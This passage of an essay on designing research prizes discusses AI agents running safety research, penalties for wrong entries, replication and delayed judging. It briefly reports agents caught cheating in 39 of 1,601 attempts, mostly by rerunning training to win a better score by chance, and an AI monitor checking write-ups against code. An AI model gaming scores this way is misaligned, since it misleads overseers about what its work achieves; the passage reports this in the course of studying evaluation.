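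Five agents worked on each problem for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, chose a method, wrote a program that trained a small open model for about half an hour, and received a score on three to five tests. For each test, Chen and colleagues measured the fraction of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score that the method had closed. They took the geometric mean of these fractions, so a method that made no progress on one test scored zero overall.

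On all ten problems, the highest-scoring method also improved the model's result on another test the agents had never seen. The methods chosen for follow-up also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

For comparison, Chen and colleagues paid 28 safety researchers $150 an hour for up to eight hours each to propose methods for seven of the problems. All had written a paper on at least one of the ten problems. On each of the seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after 6.4 hours on average. Running five agents for that long, at about $4 an hour each, would have cost about $130, not counting the computers that trained the models.

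The comparison favours the agents because they saw their scores and tried again, while the researchers submitted an idea and never learned how it did. The agents' result is also the best of roughly 150 scored methods, so luck has inflated it. For these reasons, Chen and colleagues say they don't regard the comparison as direct. A second experiment is more troubling for human entrants, because agents that started from a researcher's idea did no better than agents that chose their own direction.

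Even with these caveats, a sponsor has little reason to offer $50,000 for a better score on well-known tests, since many entrants would run agents, which the sponsor could do itself for a few hundred dollars of computing. The sponsor could instead run the agents first, publish their methods, and pay only for entries that clearly beat them.

The forum writer frmsaul (2026), in *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, argues that handing such tasks to AI would free researchers to decide what to measure, describe new threats and interpret surprising results. Chen and colleagues' agents could only work on failures that people already knew how to measure. It is also hard to quantify whether a safety technique will keep working on more capable models. Prizes for new tests therefore look more useful than prizes for scores on existing ones.

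Chen and colleagues' rules for the agents would also suit a contest between people. Each agent had to describe its method in a short paper before seeing any result, and a separate AI monitor compared the description with the code. If the paper left out a detail needed to repeat the work, the method got no score. This is stricter than the ARC Prize's rule, which didn't require entrants to explain their code.

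The agents also read one another's results and code as they worked. When Chen and colleagues removed the shared forum in a single trial on sycophancy, the best score fell from 23.3% to 17.1% of the possible improvement. As in the TopCoder experiment, many of the methods were similar, and 98% of those for sycophancy used the same basic technique. Chen and colleagues caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of those, the agent had trained the same model again in the hope of getting a better score by chance.

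### Fees, screening and penalties

A sponsor can discourage weak entries by charging a fee and refunding it to anyone who made a serious attempt, as the Royal Agricultural Society did for new inventions. Suppose the fee is $100 and the judges keep it for 80% of careless entries and, by mistake, 5% of serious ones. A serious entrant would lose $5 on average, and someone who sends fifty careless entries would lose $4,000. But if a careless entry has even a 1 in 500 chance of winning $50,000, it wins $100 on average, which is more than the $80 it loses in fees. The fee therefore works only if careless entries almost never win. People who can't afford it would need a waiver.

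Screening requires judges to recognise poor work, which the NeurIPS reviewers seemed able to do. Judges could read a one-page summary of every entry, drop the clearly weak ones and spend most of their time on the rest. Ranking people by past results, as in the 2026 model of shortlisting, would save more time but exclude newcomers. AI models could check that the code runs and that no required section is missing, but so far they are too unreliable to choose the shortlist.

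First Proof tried another approach in its October round by giving negative marks for wrong answers. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong one loses p points, an entrant gains by answering only when their chance of being right is above

p / (1 + p).

A one-point penalty requires 50% confidence, and a three-point penalty requires 75%. The cost of producing an answer may not be enough to discourage bad ones. One of First Proof's organisers told Scientific American that some systems in the previous round ran up almost $1,000 in charges to reach a wrong answer.

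Negative marks don't hurt an entrant who would otherwise have won nothing. For a penalty to work, a prize would therefore need a deposit that entrants lose if they are wrong, or a rule that counts the mistake against their other entries. It would also need judges who can recognise a wrong answer, which is realistic for a proof or a claimed counterexample. Experts often disagree about research proposals, so a penalty there would punish many entrants for the judges' mistakes and discourage unusual ideas most.

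### Grading explanation and credit separately

First Proof's reviewers also graded how clear each answer was and whether it credited earlier work. The most successful system, ProofCouncil, solved nine of the ten problems, but a third of its answers got negative average marks for their writing. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved seven, and only four of its ten answers had adequate citations. A prize awarded for correctness alone would not have penalised these faults.

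Marks for attribution would help sponsors split awards, because a sponsor has to know who supplied an earlier step in order to pay them. They would also discourage entrants from presenting a known idea as new. Checking citations takes time and knowledge of the field, so it makes sense to check only entries that might win. Separate marks for explanation would finally reward entrants for the write-up, though judges may disagree about clarity too.

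### Replication before payment

Replication can replace some of the judges' opinions with evidence. Suppose half of the results on a shortlist are real and half are luck, and a second team can repeat 90% of the real ones and 10% of the lucky ones. Paying only for results that replicate would raise the share of payments going to real results from 50% to 90%. The sponsor would fail to pay for one real result in ten, so entrants should be able to point out mistakes in the replication and ask for another attempt.

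AI should make this much cheaper. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) tested how well models choose and interpret experiments on eight AI research problems while a separate coding agent ran them. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, reached the same results as the best human expert with less than half the computing, at about a thirtieth of the cost. The model could plausibly be anywhere from 1.15 to 4.37 times as efficient as the expert. Even so, the contrast with TASTE suggests that models are much better at learning from experiments than at predicting which proposal experts will prefer. A sponsor might do better to have AI test the shortlisted ideas than score them.

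That would address disagreements about whether a technique works, but not about whether it matters. The Inverse Scaling Prize had the same difficulty, as many of its entries showed a clear trend with no serious consequences.

### Judging after a delay

Judges who wait two years can see whether anyone has used the work, but the wait makes the prize less valuable to entrants. For someone who discounts future money at 10% a year, $50,000 in two years is worth about $41,300 now. If the delay raised the judges' accuracy from 60% to 77%, the expected gain from having the better of two entries would still rise from $10,000 to about $22,300. If the judges were already right 77% of the time, the delay would have to raise that to about 83% to make up for the lower value of the prize. Nobody seems to have measured how much a delay improves judging.

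What the judges count as use also matters. Citations are easy to collect, but people cite famous authors more readily and sometimes cite a paper to criticise it. *TastyBench* (2025) tested whether models could predict how quickly a paper would gather citations. The models did badly, but the researchers suspected that citations were a flawed measure of quality. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared AI-written proposals with what researchers later published. A prize that used that comparison would reward people for anticipating where the field was already going, and could miss a good idea that everyone else had overlooked.

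Judges could instead ask other researchers which work they had used and what it changed. A report of a dead end might earn few citations, but another team could say that it had saved them two months. Entrants' friends could make such claims too, so the judges would need to see the later code or experiments. The sponsor would also have to pay part of the prize up front, or only people who can afford to wait would enter.
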